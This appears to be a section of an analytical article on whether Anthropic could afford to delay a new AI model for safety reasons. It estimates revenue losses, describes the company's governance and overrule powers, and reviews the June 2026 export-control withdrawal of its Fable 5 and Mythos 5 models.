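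The orders look less inconsistent given what Amodei means by slowing down. He told CNBC on 19 November that AI models now help to build their successors, which he compared to being able to drive at 200 miles an hour after driving at 60. Anthropic had decided to drive at perhaps 90, he said, and to spend "the rest of that surplus" on building the model "in the right way", as Huamani reports. At 90 the company would still be going 50% faster than before. It would need more chips each year, and it could use some of them for safety work. Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions" in the company, but this kind of pacing is fairly compatible with the contracts, although a full stop would not be.

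He gave no measure of speed that an outsider could check. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If last year's speed was 60, that would be 120. This may be too literal a reading of the metaphor, but it suggests that 90 is a goal rather than Anthropic's actual speed.

The promise at the Nasdaq also went further than the prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading of the October filing, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators but won't adopt the rest of Amodei's slowdown unless the whole industry does. He adds that the core of Anthropic's business plan is using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The promise and the prospectus are consistent if Anthropic would hold back a particular model it had doubts about but would not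 slow its general pace alone.

Anthropic may soon have to follow extra safety rules under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires of itself as its models improve and which it can change. In the November amendment that Rijo quotes, the company says it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger those rules.

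### How long a delay Anthropic could afford

If Anthropic delays a new model, it can keep selling the old ones and give spare chips to its safety researchers. The cost of the delay then depends mostly on how fast revenue would otherwise have grown.

Suppose revenue stays at its October rate of $81 billion a year for six months and then follows the path it would have taken, half a year late. By the end of 2030, Anthropic would have lost the last six months of the original path and gained an extra six months at the October rate. If revenue would have reached $240 billion in 2030, the loss is about $120 billion minus $40 billion, or $80 billion. If it would have levelled off at $105 billion, the loss is about $12 billion.

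Anthropic has roughly $260 billion of cash, investments and credit, so it could survive either loss. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, points out that Anthropic earned $1.1 billion of interest on its cash in the first half of 2026, more than its operating loss, though this income will disappear as it spends the money.

If its revenue stayed level and it signed no more contracts, Anthropic could barely meet its existing ones until 2031. A delay would therefore threaten its survival only if revenue fell, which could happen if a competitor released a better model in the meantime. Customers who pay by use could then leave quickly, and Anthropic could also lose some of Google's promised investment.

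It therefore matters whether competitors wait too. If the whole industry delayed, every company's revenue would come later, but a company that waited alone could lose some of its revenue for good. The contracts make waiting alone more dangerous because Anthropic would still have to pay for the computing power after those customers had left.

### Who could overrule a decision to wait

The law allows Anthropic's directors to choose safety over profit and slow down, but it doesn't require them to. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, courts generally leave such decisions alone if the directors were well informed and had no personal stake.

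Outside shareholders have little power to object. Kedrosky concludes that shareholders "supply capital, not control". According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders' company has a narrow majority of the votes on most other matters.

The founders could still remove the trust, but NPR reports that all seven founders would have to approve, along with a majority of the shareholders' votes. Tallarita gives the example of a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests. He says the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also thinks they could overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety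 body.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* that the single-mindedness that helped Anthropic succeed could become a liability once Amodei has to answer to public investors, and suggests that he may need to be more flexible. She thinks the company wants Wall Street's money without giving investors much say.

If Olson is right about his character, Amodei is more likely than most chief executives to accept an expensive delay. He refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes, and in February President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. His refusal is good evidence that the company will give up revenue on principle.

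But according to Olson, Amodei also believes that building superintelligent systems quickly is the only way to get ahead of the "least cautious actors". He might refuse to slow down as firmly as he refused the Pentagon. Former employees told her that staff feel unable to question the company line, which would make it harder for someone with Coxon's doubts to change a decision from inside.

Anthropic is also losing some of the outsiders most likely to support a delay. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's bitter split with the safety movement that helped create it. The more generous *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company with taking bold stands that sometimes required substantial sacrifices, but still calls its safety culture inadequate.

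These governance arrangements don't bind Anthropic's suppliers and lenders. A shareholder who dislikes a delay can do little except sell, but a landlord or lender can demand payment and sue. The arrangements therefore protect a decision to wait only as long as Anthropic can pay its bills.

### When Anthropic has held models back

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to stop selling its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An export-control order of 12 June barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic disputed the reasons but complied. It took both models offline (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller,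 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and the models returned on 1 July.

There seems to be no public figure for how much revenue Anthropic lost from this. The models were unavailable for about 18 days, a fifth of the second quarter. At the rates it was earning between May and September, Anthropic would have brought in roughly $2.3 billion to $3.3 billion from all its products in that time. If the two models made up a quarter of sales, and half of that business moved to older Claude models, Anthropic would have lost about $300 million to $400 million. Both shares are guesses, but a loss of that size would be only about 3% of the quarter's revenue.

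The accounts suggest the loss was manageable. Second-quarter revenue still exceeded the company's projection. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and some customers who left in June may not have returned. But Nolan's account of those results doesn't mention the withdrawal, and Anthropic's weaker models that summer could alone explain the slowdown.

There is also no evidence that chips stood idle. Anthropic was short of capacity both before and after the withdrawal, so it could probably use any freed chips to run its older models. Some chips could still have been idle for a few days in June, because moving work between models takes time.

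The order took away models that customers were already using and gave Anthropic no time to plan. Anthropic could schedule a delay that it chose itself, and customers would keep their current models while they waited for the new one. Its own researchers could also keep testing the new model, which is the purpose of waiting. In these respects, a chosen delay should cost Anthropic less per day than the order did.

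But a pause that Anthropic chose could last much longer than June's 18 days, and competitors could use the time to catch up. Amodei would also have to take the blame, whereas in June he could point to an order that Anthropic disputed. Anthropic also had no public share price that could fall in June. The June withdrawal is decent evidence that Anthropic can afford a short interruption, but it doesn't show whether the company would choose one.

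Anthropic restricted Mythos in April because of the model's hacking ability. That decision probably cost little, because Anthropic was so short of chips that it could sell nearly all its capacity anyway. Much more capacity will arrive from 2027. If demand has not kept up, holding back a model could leave Anthropic with chips that earn no revenue, making the decision far more expensive. Ordering cautiously would therefore protect Anthropic's freedom to delay a model as well as its solvency.
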